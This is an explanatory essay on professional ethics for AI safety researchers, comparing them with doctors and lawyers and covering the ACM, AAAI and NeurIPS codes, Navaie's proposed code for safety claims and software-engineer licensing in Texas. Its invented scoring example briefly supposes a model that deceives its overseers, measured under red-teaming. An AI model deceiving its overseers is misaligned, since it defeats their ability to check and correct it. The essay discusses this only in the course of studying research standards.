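# Professional ethics and norms for AI safety researchers

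## What makes a profession, and how AI safety research differs

AI safety researchers try to find, measure or reduce the serious harms that AI systems could cause. Some work at universities, non-profits and government institutes, and many work for the companies that build these systems. Unlike doctors, who need a licence and can lose it, they can work without one. The ACM and the AAAI, societies for computing and AI researchers, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have codes of ethics. People have also proposed licences or oaths for those who build AI, but as of late 2026 no body can bar a safety researcher from the field for failing the public.

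Professional ethics deals with the duties people have because of their work, in addition to the duties everyone has. Knowing where the duties of older professions come from can help show what could hold AI safety researchers to such duties. The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Profession and Professionalism*, counts at least four ordinary senses of "profession", including one in which a thief who steals for a living is a professional. Scholars offer two rival explanations of the narrower sense, which includes medicine but not theft. In the expertise account, a profession's authority comes from specialised knowledge and control over who may practise, while in the commitment account it comes from a public promise to serve some good.

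AI safety researchers could start acting as a profession right away if a profession's authority comes from a promise. But if it comes from knowledge and control, they will struggle to do so until they control something their employers need.

### The expertise account

In *The System of Professions*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott describes professions as competing for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a certain kind of problem, with abstract knowledge determining who wins. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), an essay on Abbott's book, quotes his remark that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, so neither of these sets a profession apart. Abstract knowledge does, because people who have it can redefine problems and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism and hyperactivity in children.

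Another sociologist, Eliot Freidson (1989), argues in *Theory and the Professions* that the members of a profession control who may enter it, how newcomers train and how the work is done. Crafts such as carpentry have often had that control too, so Freidson adds that professional work requires theoretical knowledge, which members of the profession teach in universities. An occupation cannot keep outsiders away by itself, so its leaders try to persuade the state to do so by arguing that lay people can neither do the work nor judge how well someone else has done it. That argument raises a worry about abuse. Freidson thinks that codes of ethics partly answer this worry by showing the state and the public that the profession takes abuse seriously, and by providing guidelines for acting against it.

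The best argument for this account is that it explains how professionals can act on their scruples. Freidson calls it "almost meaningless" to talk of serving the common good without saying what makes that service possible, and gives a reasonably secure income as an example. If a hospital doctor refuses an improper order, and the law lets the hospital replace her only with another doctor who has the same training and is subject to the same rules, her refusal has a much better chance of changing the outcome than that of an equally conscientious employee whom anyone may replace.

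The account explains duty less well. In *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, Wolinsky (1988) sets out Freidson's earlier theory of how American medicine won its independence around 1910. According to the theory, the public had to believe that doctors put service first, whether or not they did. Once a profession has won that independence, nobody outside it can regulate it, and it may let its standards slip. Freidson thought this had happened in medicine, which he accused of "insularity and a mistaken arrogance about its mission in the world". The knowledge and control that enabled doctors to serve patients also let them neglect patients with few consequences for themselves.

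According to *Toward an ethics of expertise*, professionals have special responsibilities because they receive power, respect and above-average incomes from others who presume that they are experts. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open what those responsibilities are, and expertise does not settle that question. Salloch (2016), in *Same same but different*, draws on the philosopher Eric Vogelstein to argue that medical training gives doctors no special skill in moral reasoning, so a medical association has no special authority on a question such as assisted suicide. Similarly, an AI researcher may know better than anyone how likely a system is to fail, and still have no more right than other citizens to decide how much risk the public should bear.

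### The commitment account

In *The Ground of Professional Ethics*, Daryl Koehn (1994) bases professional authority on a public pledge rather than on expertise (one chapter is titled "The untrustworthiness of professional expertise") or a contract with the client. Koehn accepts that clients may expect professionals to promote their interests, but denies that professionals must do whatever a client wants. A pledge to the public can limit what a client may ask, whereas a private contract alone would let the two parties agree to almost anything legal.

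Davis gives the more detailed argument. He defines a profession as a group of people in the same occupation who have chosen to organise themselves to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must do so by morally permissible means and meet standards beyond what the law, the market and ordinary morality already require. Engineers, for instance, organise to produce and maintain safe and useful objects. Davis argues that the extra standards bind members because they voluntarily benefit from the profession's reputation. A woman who wants engineering work has to tell employers that she is an engineer, which helps her because other engineers maintain a reputation for keeping certain standards. She was free not to say it. If she takes the job and then does less than the standards require, she benefits from a cooperative practice without doing her part. Davis counts this as cheating, which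 is wrong, so she has a moral obligation, other things being equal, to meet the standards.

This argument shows how a rule that isn't part of ordinary morality can bind someone without help from the state. Davis regards licences and legal monopolies as features of bureaucracy that a profession can do without. He thinks high pay and status are inessential too. He counts nurses as a profession but not technical managers, who typically earn much more, because technical managers share no moral ideal and no common standards for pursuing one.

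Davis's argument is hard to apply to AI safety because it needs standards that members already accept in practice. When a researcher says "I work on AI safety", an employer learns roughly what she works on, but neither the employer nor the public has an agreed standard to hold her to. Davis also says that people declare membership of a profession only when it benefits them overall, and a researcher who found the duties of "safety" too burdensome could call herself a machine-learning engineer and keep much the same job.

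On Davis's argument, a professional who cheats most plainly wrongs the fellow members who kept the rules and the employer who relied on her word. The public comes in only through the content of the profession's ideal. Eriksen (2015), in *What is professional integrity?*, partly fills this gap by holding that professions ask for the public's trust and thereby create legitimate expectations. But a group can also promise the wrong thing. A promise to "advance AI responsibly", for example, could satisfy everyone who made it and give the public almost nothing. Vogelstein objects, and Salloch agrees, that agreement among professionals cannot make a norm right, and that a norm without independent moral reasons behind it is arbitrary.

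### Codes, credentials, licences and discipline

Both accounts refer to codes of ethics, credentials, licences and discipline, which are easy to confuse. A code of ethics sets out members' duties in writing, with or without penalties for breaking them. A credential is proof of training or competence that the law does not require for the work. A licence is legal permission required to do certain work, and the authority that grants it can take it away. Discipline is the process in which an organization hears a complaint against a member, decides whether the member broke the rules, and imposes a penalty if so.

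Medicine has all of these. To become a physician, a person must take a degree, work under supervision, pass examinations and, in most countries, get a licence. Where the law lets doctors practise a specialty without a certificate in it, the certificate is only a credential. In Germany, 17 chambers of physicians each discipline the doctors in their own territory. Salloch reports that a chamber can admonish, rebuke or fine a member.

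German research rules also show how much the effect of an ethics review depends on the committee's power to refuse approval. The doctors' professional code requires a physician planning research on human subjects to obtain advice from an ethics committee first. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) explains that the committee can only advise under that code, but that a physician may not begin a trial covered by drug law without its approval. Even if the same committee reviews both kinds of research with equal care, it can stop only the drug trials.

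Outside medicine, occupations often have some of these instruments without the others. Davis mentions the Certified Computer Professional, a credential whose holders have no monopoly. The law protects the title from counterfeits, much as it protects a trademark, but anyone may program computers. Boddington (2017), in *Codes of Professional Ethics*, distinguishes the hard power that may back a code from soft power. Hard power includes expulsion from a body that practitioners must belong to. Soft power is colleagues' respect for the body and its code, which can fade even if the code stays the same.

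### Professional capture

Professional capture happens when professionals' judgement or conduct bends towards the interests of whoever employs or pays them. Freidson describes the mechanism without using the phrase. Professionals decide most of what they do and how when their clients are many, unorganised and individually weak, but clients who are few, sophisticated, well organised and powerful "call many of the shots". Prestige is poor evidence of independence. In a study of Chicago lawyers that Freidson cites, John Heinz and Edward Laumann found that lawyers at large firms serving corporations had more money and prestige than neighbourhood lawyers but less power over their clients.

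Regulatory capture occurs when a public agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Professional capture occurs within the profession, so it can do damage even when the agency is honest or there is no agency. An honest official who relies on a company's own safety staff to say what a system can do will reach the wrong decision if those staff have learned to ignore bad news. The remedies also differ. Rules on officials' outside jobs and industry contacts may protect a regulator, but a professional needs a way to report unwelcome findings without losing her livelihood.

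Professionals can work for a company without being captured by it. A company's lawyers must uphold the law, and its internal auditors must follow accounting principles, even when the company would profit from a breach. CEBE, an online reference on business ethics, describes both as gatekeepers inside the firm. In a 1980s dispute over how employment affected American medicine, John McKinlay argued that doctors who worked for corporations were losing control of their work like any other labourers. Freidson replied, in Wolinsky's account, that employed doctors took orders from other doctors, so the profession as a whole kept its independence even as individual doctors lost some of theirs. Even if Freidson was right about medicine, his argument offers little reassurance about AI, because a safety researcher at an AI company ultimately answers to executives who have products to release and owe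 no allegiance to a profession of AI safety.

### Why a checklist can fail while everyone complies

Boddington's project at the University of Oxford on codes of ethics for AI warned that codes and regulations may encourage people to "work to rule", doing what the text demands and no more. The project singled out safety as an area where this could be especially harmful. A compliance checklist, which someone who distrusts professionals' judgement may prefer, carries this risk because a person can tick off each requirement without judging whether its purpose has been met. In one of the project's examples, investigators running a study across several sites shop around for an ethics review board that will approve it, so approval is no longer much evidence that a study is ethical.

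A company can meet a requirement without serving its purpose. Suppose a rule requires a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. The company can run a brief test, with careless instructions to the model and none of the tools a determined criminal would give it, and record that the test found nothing. It has then complied with the rule. Whoever wrote the rule could have demanded a better test, but only by foreseeing this way of running a bad one, and rule-makers foresee less when a technology changes quickly. The Oxford project makes a related point about ethics in general, that some things of great value are very hard to put into words, most likely where change is rapid and partly unknown.

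A code can also do harm by making staff complacent. The Oxford project warns that they may feel they have "done the ethics" and can get on with the job, or that ethics is another department's business. The American company Enron had an inspiring code, but it still collapsed after massive mismanagement.

Checklists are still worth using. Medical journals now refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers did not publicly register before starting, a rule that another page from the University of Oxford project traces to concern about drug companies hiding negative results. Registration is a simple box to tick, but it does some good because an early public record makes a missing result visible, and because the journals, which do not work for the drug company, can reject the paper. A checklist is most useful when the easiest way to satisfy an item also serves its purpose, and when someone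 other than the person filling it in can reject it.

### AI safety research beside medicine and law

A doctor's patient or a lawyer's client can ask questions, complain, or go to someone else. An AI safety researcher usually has no individual client, and the people at risk are members of the public who have never heard of her. If she does her work badly, they may never find out, and they could not dismiss her if they did. Her employer is the closest thing she has to a client, and it is the kind of client that Freidson thought would be in control, because only a few companies can build the most capable systems and each knows a great deal about the work it is paying for. Skilled researchers are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power, but only as individuals.

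AI safety researchers at companies often study a hazard that their own employer is creating and hopes to sell. Doctors, by contrast, ordinarily treat illnesses that their hospital did not cause, although hospitals do sometimes harm patients. In-house lawyers are in a similar position to safety researchers when the company's own conduct is the legal problem, but they hold a licence from an outside authority and can truthfully tell an executive that obeying him might end their careers. Safety researchers have no such authority to point to, and may lose their jobs if they disobey.

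AI safety researchers also lack settled methods. A medical tribunal can compare what a doctor did with what competent doctors generally do. Competent AI safety researchers may disagree about whether a given test shows anything, and without an accepted standard of good work it is hard to call anyone negligent. The Oxford project noted in 2016 that specialists may not fully understand how some AI systems reach their results. Codes of ethics generally assume that professionals control what they make, and exist largely to protect everyone else from the power this gives them. AI specialists still know more than the public, but perhaps not enough to give the assurances a code would require.

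When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) mapped research on AI safety and AI ethics for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two established conferences. Of their 1,780 safety papers, 383 came from an earlier survey, and they collected the other 1,397 themselves from laboratories, other organisations and individual researchers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. Their collection shows that a good part of the safety literature comes from companies that sell AI systems, although the proportions depend on how they searched and do not measure the companies' share of the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that the newest work often appears in preprints and on blogs before peer review.

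Anyone can do AI safety research and call it that. This openness lets an outsider with no credentials publish a flaw that a company missed, where a closed guild might have ignored her; Salloch counts elitism and monopoly among the standing hazards of professionalism. But openness also means that nobody can be expelled from the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention one young professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Such an association can bring people together and perhaps write standards, but researchers don't need to join it to find work.

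An example from biology suggests that even stronger self-government would not be enough. Salloch examined a German proposal to have research ethics committees judge whether biomedical studies could help someone make weapons. These committees exist mainly to protect research participants, but a misused pathogen threatens people far outside the study. She concluded that such risks reach beyond the scientific community and call for legal oversight alongside professional self-control. She also noted that scientists who regulate themselves tend to avoid restricting research. The same reasoning applies to AI safety researchers, with the added problem that many of them do not control the research.

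### Four questions for any arrangement

Any scheme for holding AI safety researchers to a public duty has to specify whom it binds, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for a breach. In Germany, the medical chamber's members are bound by a professional code, and the chamber checks compliance and imposes penalties ranging from an admonition to a fine. The weak point of this arrangement is that doctors are judging other doctors.

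The first question is difficult for AI because a company's promise, an individual's pledge and a rule for a whole occupation bind different people. A company can break its promise without any of its researchers breaking theirs. The second question matters because a vague duty is nearly impossible to breach. On the remaining two, the expertise and commitment accounts lead to different expectations. If Abbott and Freidson are right, an arrangement should hold when researchers control something their employer cannot easily get elsewhere, and give way under pressure when they do not. Koehn and Davis give more reason to expect that a clear public promise will change what people do even where nobody can punish them for breaking it. Medicine cannot be used to decide between these expectations because doctors have both the control and the promise, so cases where people had only one of the two are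 more informative.

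## Codes of ethics without enforcement

In 1972 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted a code of ethics for software work. The code gave computing professionals a public promise, but they have had no control over who may practise. The ACM revised the code in July 2018, for the first time since 1992 (ACM, 2018). Six months later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a version for AI professionals. If the commitment account is right, these codes should change what researchers do.

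### What the ACM and AAAI codes require

The ACM and AAAI codes both make the public good "the paramount consideration", and parts of the AAAI text copy ACM's almost word for word, with "AI professional" in place of "computing professional". Neither offers an algorithm for solving ethical problems. Several principles may apply to the same case, some more strongly than others, and members have to weigh them.

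The parts of the AAAI code most relevant to safety research concern harm and evaluation. Members must report any signs of risk in a system that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", but only after careful assessment, because a misguided report can also do harm. Members must also give employers, users and the public objective evaluations of computer systems, and should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. A system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted must be reassessed frequently as it evolves in use, or it should not be deployed. Taken literally, this rule is demanding for companies that sell models with abilities their own staff did not expect.

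The AAAI code's duty of confidentiality can conflict with its duty of honesty. Members should protect trade secrets, research data and other confidential information unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the code itself. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". Suppose a researcher finds that her company's model can help plan cyberattacks, and that her managers have told customers it cannot. The code requires honesty about a system's capabilities and potential problems, so her test results are arguably evidence of a breach, and she may disclose them. But the code does not name the appropriate authorities. She might consider a regulator, a legislator or a journalist appropriate, while a company lawyer might argue that none of them qualifies. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 raised the same conflict.

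Members may also turn down work, since a professional's own ethical judgement should be the "final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. But the code does not protect a member from being dismissed for refusing, because it binds only members, not their employers.

### What a breach can cost

AAAI members who notice a breach should consider reporting it to the association. Its Executive Council, or a committee it appoints, may then review the report and discipline the member responsible for the breach, including by expulsion.

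ACM has a more elaborate procedure. Under the version in force in August 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days to file. If the chair of ACM's ethics committee decided to pursue the complaint, a preliminary inquiry followed. A member who rejected the chair's recommended penalty could have a hearing before ACM's Council. The Council could impose a penalty only if it found a breach more likely than not and three-quarters voted in favor. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM, to expulsion. Some bans may last a lifetime, according to SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers. ACM's president heard appeals, which now go to a committee.

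This is real discipline, but it is a poor check on AI companies for two reasons. ACM could decline any complaint in which another organisation had "a more substantial interest", or which was already the subject of legal action. A dispute over safety work inside a company would often meet one of these conditions. ACM also kept its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably could, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often it punishes anyone, or for what. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, some people think ACM should disclose more about the violations it finds.

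Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, points out that someone whom ACM expels can carry on working, because the work needs no licence. A ban on publishing with ACM could seriously hurt a young academic who needs papers to get a permanent post, but it would barely affect a researcher whose company posts her results on its own website.

### The NeurIPS code

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, controls who gets a place on its programme, and many researchers want one. Its code of ethics covers how they do their research and what might follow from it. Some of the rules on how research is done are precise. For instance, researchers who hire people online to label data must pay them at least the minimum wage where those people live.

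On consequences, NeurIPS mostly asks researchers to "consider" harms, such as whether foreseeable uses of their technology could injure or kill people, open security holes or help someone commit fraud. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, they should release it with safeguards. NeurIPS refuses only a few things outright, such as research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

The code also informs a submission checklist, which states more concretely what authors must communicate. Authors can describe the consequences they know of or expect in the checklist or in a separate section of the paper. People can report suspected violations to a hotline, and NeurIPS may bar the authors from presenting the work.

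Unlike the two societies, NeurIPS can reject a paper that a researcher is trying to publish. But an author can comply with a duty to consider misuse by thinking about it for five minutes and then going ahead. NeurIPS also has power only over work that people submit to it, so it can't act against a company that releases a dangerous model without submitting a paper.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

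ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), to their knowledge the first study to do so. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

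Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. McNamara and colleagues told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The team drew the scenarios from questions on a programmers' forum and from an earlier study of business ethics. Two resembled real scandals: Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests and an engineer taking self-driving car code from Waymo.

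The two groups did not differ significantly on any vignette, among students or among professionals. McNamara and colleagues got the same result when they excluded the two students who had neither opened the code nor stayed on the briefing page for at least thirty seconds. "We were unable to find any effect," Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the team's university.

The study could have missed a modest effect. On the vignette about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics (35 of 49) chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who did not see it (33 of 56). With groups this small, that gap could easily be chance. On other vignettes, the code of ethics had almost no room to help. For example, all but two students in each group declined to take the Waymo-like code home. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the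 experiment measured what the code of ethics adds to a general reminder. Participants reported what they would do, with no job or bonus at stake.

The experiment isn't a good test of the commitment account either, because none of the participants promised to follow the code and fewer than half had heard of ACM. But it is evidence against the hope that an employer can get better decisions just by giving people a code.

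Another result was more encouraging. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to build it. Knowing how the scandal ended may have deterred the nineteen, but McNamara and colleagues did not assign that knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may already have been more careful.

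Studies in other fields have had mixed results on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that suggests one reason for the difference. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

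### What medicine has behind its principles

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had adopted principles similar to the four classic ones in medical ethics. Mittelstadt thinks this resemblance gives AI principles more credibility than they deserve. He argues that principles work in medicine because of four other conditions, all of which AI development lacks.

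Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers, their users and the people whom a system affects may want different things, and a company's employees owe their main duty to shareholders. Doctors have also spent a long time working out what good conduct is, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States.

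Medicine also has proven methods of turning principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards decide hard cases, and their decisions guide later ones. In AI, nearly everyone can sign a commitment to "fairness" because people with opposed political views can each read their own meaning into the word, and their disagreement comes out only when someone has to build a system. In medicine, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Mittelstadt says that without anything comparable, AI developers lose nothing by signing a vague code, and signing makes them look trustworthy.

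His argument is about AI development in general, and the first part applies less well to safety researchers, who have something closer to a common aim because they all say they want to prevent serious harm. They may disagree about which harms matter most, but doctors also disagree about health. The rest of the argument applies to safety researchers with little change.

Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems first. He also wants AI ethics to cover businesses as well as individuals, because codes for individual professionals direct attention to unethical people and away from unethical business models. A safety team could follow every rule in the AAAI code while its company released a system against the team's advice.

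### Reich's case for building norms anyway

The political philosopher Rob Reich agrees that AI is far behind medicine, but he has more faith in researchers' ability to hold one another to shared norms. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), he compared the field to a "late-stage teenager", aware of its new powers but not yet able to restrain itself. His model is how biomedical researchers handled CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, worried about what someone like Hitler might do with it. She helped bring researchers together, and they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later edited embryos, Reich says, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and no journal would publish him. The Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

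Reich doubts that anything like this would happen in AI. He imagines someone building a model that predicts from a person's face how likely they are to commit a crime. He considers this equivalent to discredited race science, but thinks the developer would face no professional consequences.

Scientists need no licensing system or statute to ostracise someone, so the CRISPR case suggests that norms can be enforced without everything on Mittelstadt's list. But the norm did not prevent the experiment, and a government imposed the harshest penalty. Biologists also depend on journals and research funders, so exclusion harms their careers. An AI researcher with a well-paid company job has less to lose from the disapproval of people outside the company, although it might affect her when she looks for her next job.

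Some of Reich's proposals would let reviewers do more than express disapproval. He wants AI to have review boards like those that must approve research on human subjects. He also describes a pilot at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that requires grant applicants to go through a review of their project's effects on society before they receive funding. He sees little value in codes that only one company follows, because bad practices can continue elsewhere.

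### A code for safety claims

The codes so far apply to computing or AI research as a whole. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes one specifically for safety research, which deals more with evidence than with conduct. An epistemic norm is a standard for when a research community should accept or challenge a claim, and Navaie thinks safety research needs stricter ones than the rest of AI. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, so a 99.9% success rate may be excellent. Safety researchers care most about the remaining 0.1%, because they have to show that a system won't misbehave even when someone tries to make it.

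Navaie's code has eight principles:

1. **Transparency.** Researchers register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models.
2. **Full reporting.** They report failures as well as successes, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest.
3. **Proportionate claims.** They match the strength of each claim to the evidence for it.
4. **Independent verification.** For any major safety claim, they commission at least one outside team to repeat the work and try to break the result.
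5. **Stewardship.** They keep datasets and models available in versions that others can cite.
6. **Red-teaming.** They have people attack the system to find its failures, and publish the findings with the paper.
7. **Uncertainty.** They keep an up-to-date register of what they do not know.
8. **Decision relevance.** They set out what a result does and does not imply, and when someone may rely on it.

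The eighth principle in Navaie's paper is first "epistemic hygiene", which covers habits such as labelling speculation clearly, but it becomes "decision relevance" in the scoring rules.

A scorer gives a paper 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met) on each principle. The scorer may use only the paper and the material it links to, and gives the lower score when in doubt. An offer to supply data "on request" does not count unless the paper explains how to get access. Navaie also sets stricter requirements for claims with higher stakes. Someone proposing an early idea need only label conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple register of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs outside verification or an adversarial test, a red-team report and an uncertainty audit. A claim used to justify releasing a system must normally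 meet all eight principles.

### Withholding dangerous material

Full openness could be dangerous in safety research, because a paper on how to make a model misbehave is also a set of instructions. Navaie therefore proposes four levels of disclosure. At the first level, everything is public. At the second, researchers remove the dangerous parts before publishing and record why. At the third, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who have agreed to terms. At the fourth, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk has fallen. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

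Each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert, although a company may sometimes use its own safety team in place of the expert. The committee describes who could misuse the material and how, estimates the likely harm, and considers whether redaction or limited access would be enough. It then chooses a level on the ladder and sets a date or condition for reconsidering. Members sign a public log entry under their own names. If someone challenges the restriction, a new committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. Claims used to justify a release need a standing body that keeps minutes.

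This is clearly better than a company saying only "we can't share that for safety reasons". The committee's membership is a weakness, because the lead researcher helps decide whether outsiders may inspect her own evidence, and a reviewer from outside the study may still work for the same company. However, Navaie requires a named reviewer from outside the organisation for claims that a method reduces a catastrophic risk and for claims used to justify a release.

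### Scoring an invented claim

Suppose researchers at an AI company report that a new training method cuts the rate at which a model deceives its overseers from 12% to 1%. They compare it with two older methods, describe the tests in detail and repeat them under changed conditions. They post versioned test code but withhold the model "for safety". A second team at the company gets the same result, and some colleagues spend a week trying to make the model deceive them. The paper ends with a short paragraph on limitations. Under Navaie's rules, the paper might score as follows.

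| Principle | What the invented paper did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Released test code, but gave no access route or review date for the model | 1 |
| Full reporting | Disclosed its funding and some limitations, but not that outsiders lack access to the model | 1 |
| Proportionate claims | Gave clear measures, comparisons and a robustness check | 2 |
| Independent verification | Had only colleagues repeat the work | 1 |
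| Stewardship | Numbered its code versions, but gave no permanent identifier or maintenance plan | 1 |
| Red-teaming | Had colleagues attack the model, but did not specify what threat they were simulating | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Offered only a general remark that results may not carry over to other models | 0 |
| Decision relevance | Mentioned release decisions, but gave no guidance on when to rely on the result | 1 |

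The paper claims to reduce deceptive failures, but it misses every minimum that Navaie sets for such a claim. No outsider has checked the result, the red-team report lacks a required part, there is no uncertainty audit, and the company withheld the model without following the ladder. The paper still scores 8 out of 16 points. Because the total hides these failures, the scores are best read one principle at a time, as Navaie presents them.

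### What the pilot and the audit found

Navaie has registered a plan to have two people code at least 30 papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably even in conditions that nobody tested. So far he has coded 10 alone, checking each for five practices. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and only one met that for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

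Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for that last finding. If 27.8% of all such papers had independent verification, a random sample of 10 would contain none about 4% of the time, so a much higher true rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. That is probably right, but the measure is harsh, because other teams usually repeat a study after it comes out, too late for the original paper to cite the replication. The pilot therefore shows that these authors did not arrange the outside checks that Navaie's code would require before publishing a major safety claim, but it does not show that nobody ever checked their work.

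In a separate exercise, Navaie applied the full scoring rules to eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 scores to compare, and the two agreed on about 20. Navaie reports a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

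A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the weighted version, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. A kappa of 0.79 means that the two scorers disagreed about a fifth as much as chance would predict. That is good agreement, but it is based on three papers and, as Navaie acknowledges, his own team ran the audit. It shows that two people can apply the rules in much the same way. Navaie leaves it to later work to test whether papers with higher scores lead to safer systems.

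The averages also raise doubts about how informative the scores are. Navaie sorted the papers into four groups by subject. All eight papers scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty, and every group averaged 1 on proportionate claims and on decision relevance, so on half of the principles the scores did not distinguish one kind of research from another. Navaie describes independent verification as "near zero" in every group, but the averages are 0.75 for papers on training models with human feedback, 0 for red-teaming papers and 1 for the other two groups. These averages are not near zero, though they are compatible with little outside verification, because a 1 on this principle can mean thorough checking by the authors themselves.

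### Would it become another checklist?

Navaie accepts that a scored code could invite box-ticking, like any other checklist, and proposes seven countermeasures. Conferences and funders would audit a random sample of papers to see whether the promised materials exist, and a lottery would pick some higher-stakes claims for outside verification. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files so that anyone could detect later changes. They would also keep a public channel for corrections, log everything they withhold, include certain facts in every red-team report, and disclose any access to models or computing power that outsiders lack.

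He does not expect these measures to stop all gaming. He argues that even a code people sometimes game is better than none, because it makes their practices visible, and that a hostile replication is harder to fake than a ticked box. He concedes that a rich organisation could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

The random audits and the lottery are the most promising of the seven because someone other than the author does the checking. Their effect depends on what happens to a paper that fails. If a lab has a one-in-twenty chance of selection and loses nothing when it fails, the lottery will not change its behaviour. Navaie says the lottery stops a lab from avoiding verification by placing its strongest claims in a lower tier, but the draw covers only the two highest tiers. A lab could avoid the draw by calling its safety claim ordinary research, unless someone outside the lab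 checked the label.

Navaie acknowledges that a company would hesitate to go first, because it would pay for hostile replications and extra documentation while its competitors spent their money on better models. He therefore looks to institutions with leverage. Conferences could refuse safety papers that lack the required evidence, and regulators and public buyers could ask for it. Funders could set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets to pay teams to try to refute prominent claims.

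The paper does not name a conference, funder or laboratory that has adopted the code. Navaie plans to test the code in four stages, ending with a trial with one of these bodies. Until the later stages are complete, he describes it as a proposal and "not a validated intervention".

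## Licensing software and AI engineers

A licensing board can stop someone from working, which the ACM's code could not do. According to the expertise account, professionals need this kind of control to act on their duty to the public. US states license engineers, and the attempt to extend licensing to software gives some evidence about whether the account is right.

### Texas, the ACM and an exam that few people took

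Since 1937, people in Texas had needed a licence to use "engineer" as a professional title. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers, which grants the licences, recognised software engineering as a separate field. It asked two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define what a licensing exam should test. The societies had worked together since 1993 on a code of ethics, a curriculum and an agreed account of what software engineers should know.

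In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The ACM stayed on a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society until June 2000, when it withdrew because the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. White and Simons (2002) explain the decision in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers*. A software engineer could get a licence only by becoming a Professional Engineer, which meant passing tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take the licence as an authoritative assurance that its holder could produce dependable software, and the council thought the field was too immature to give that assurance.

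*Not Now, Not Like This*, a column defending the council's position, contrasts programs with buildings. Someone can certify that a building's design is sound partly because building codes exist. Programs had no such codes, and nobody knew how to write a test that would guarantee public safety. Several council members also worried that organizations funded by licensing fees saw software engineers as a source of growth.

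Some members of the panel that advised the council thought that states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM should help them do it well. Most feared that the ACM's help would give people false confidence that experts knew how to keep software safe. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that the usual grounds for licensing applied to software as much as to any other professional work, since medical devices, factories and aircraft now depended on it. This is a good argument that bad software is dangerous, but it doesn't address the ACM's doubt that an exam would make software safer.

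When a Texas state board offered software engineers a licence, one of their main societies opposed it, largely because the society thought software engineers did not yet know enough to justify one. This runs against Freidson's expectation that occupations will seek a monopoly from the state, but it fits Abbott's emphasis on abstract knowledge.

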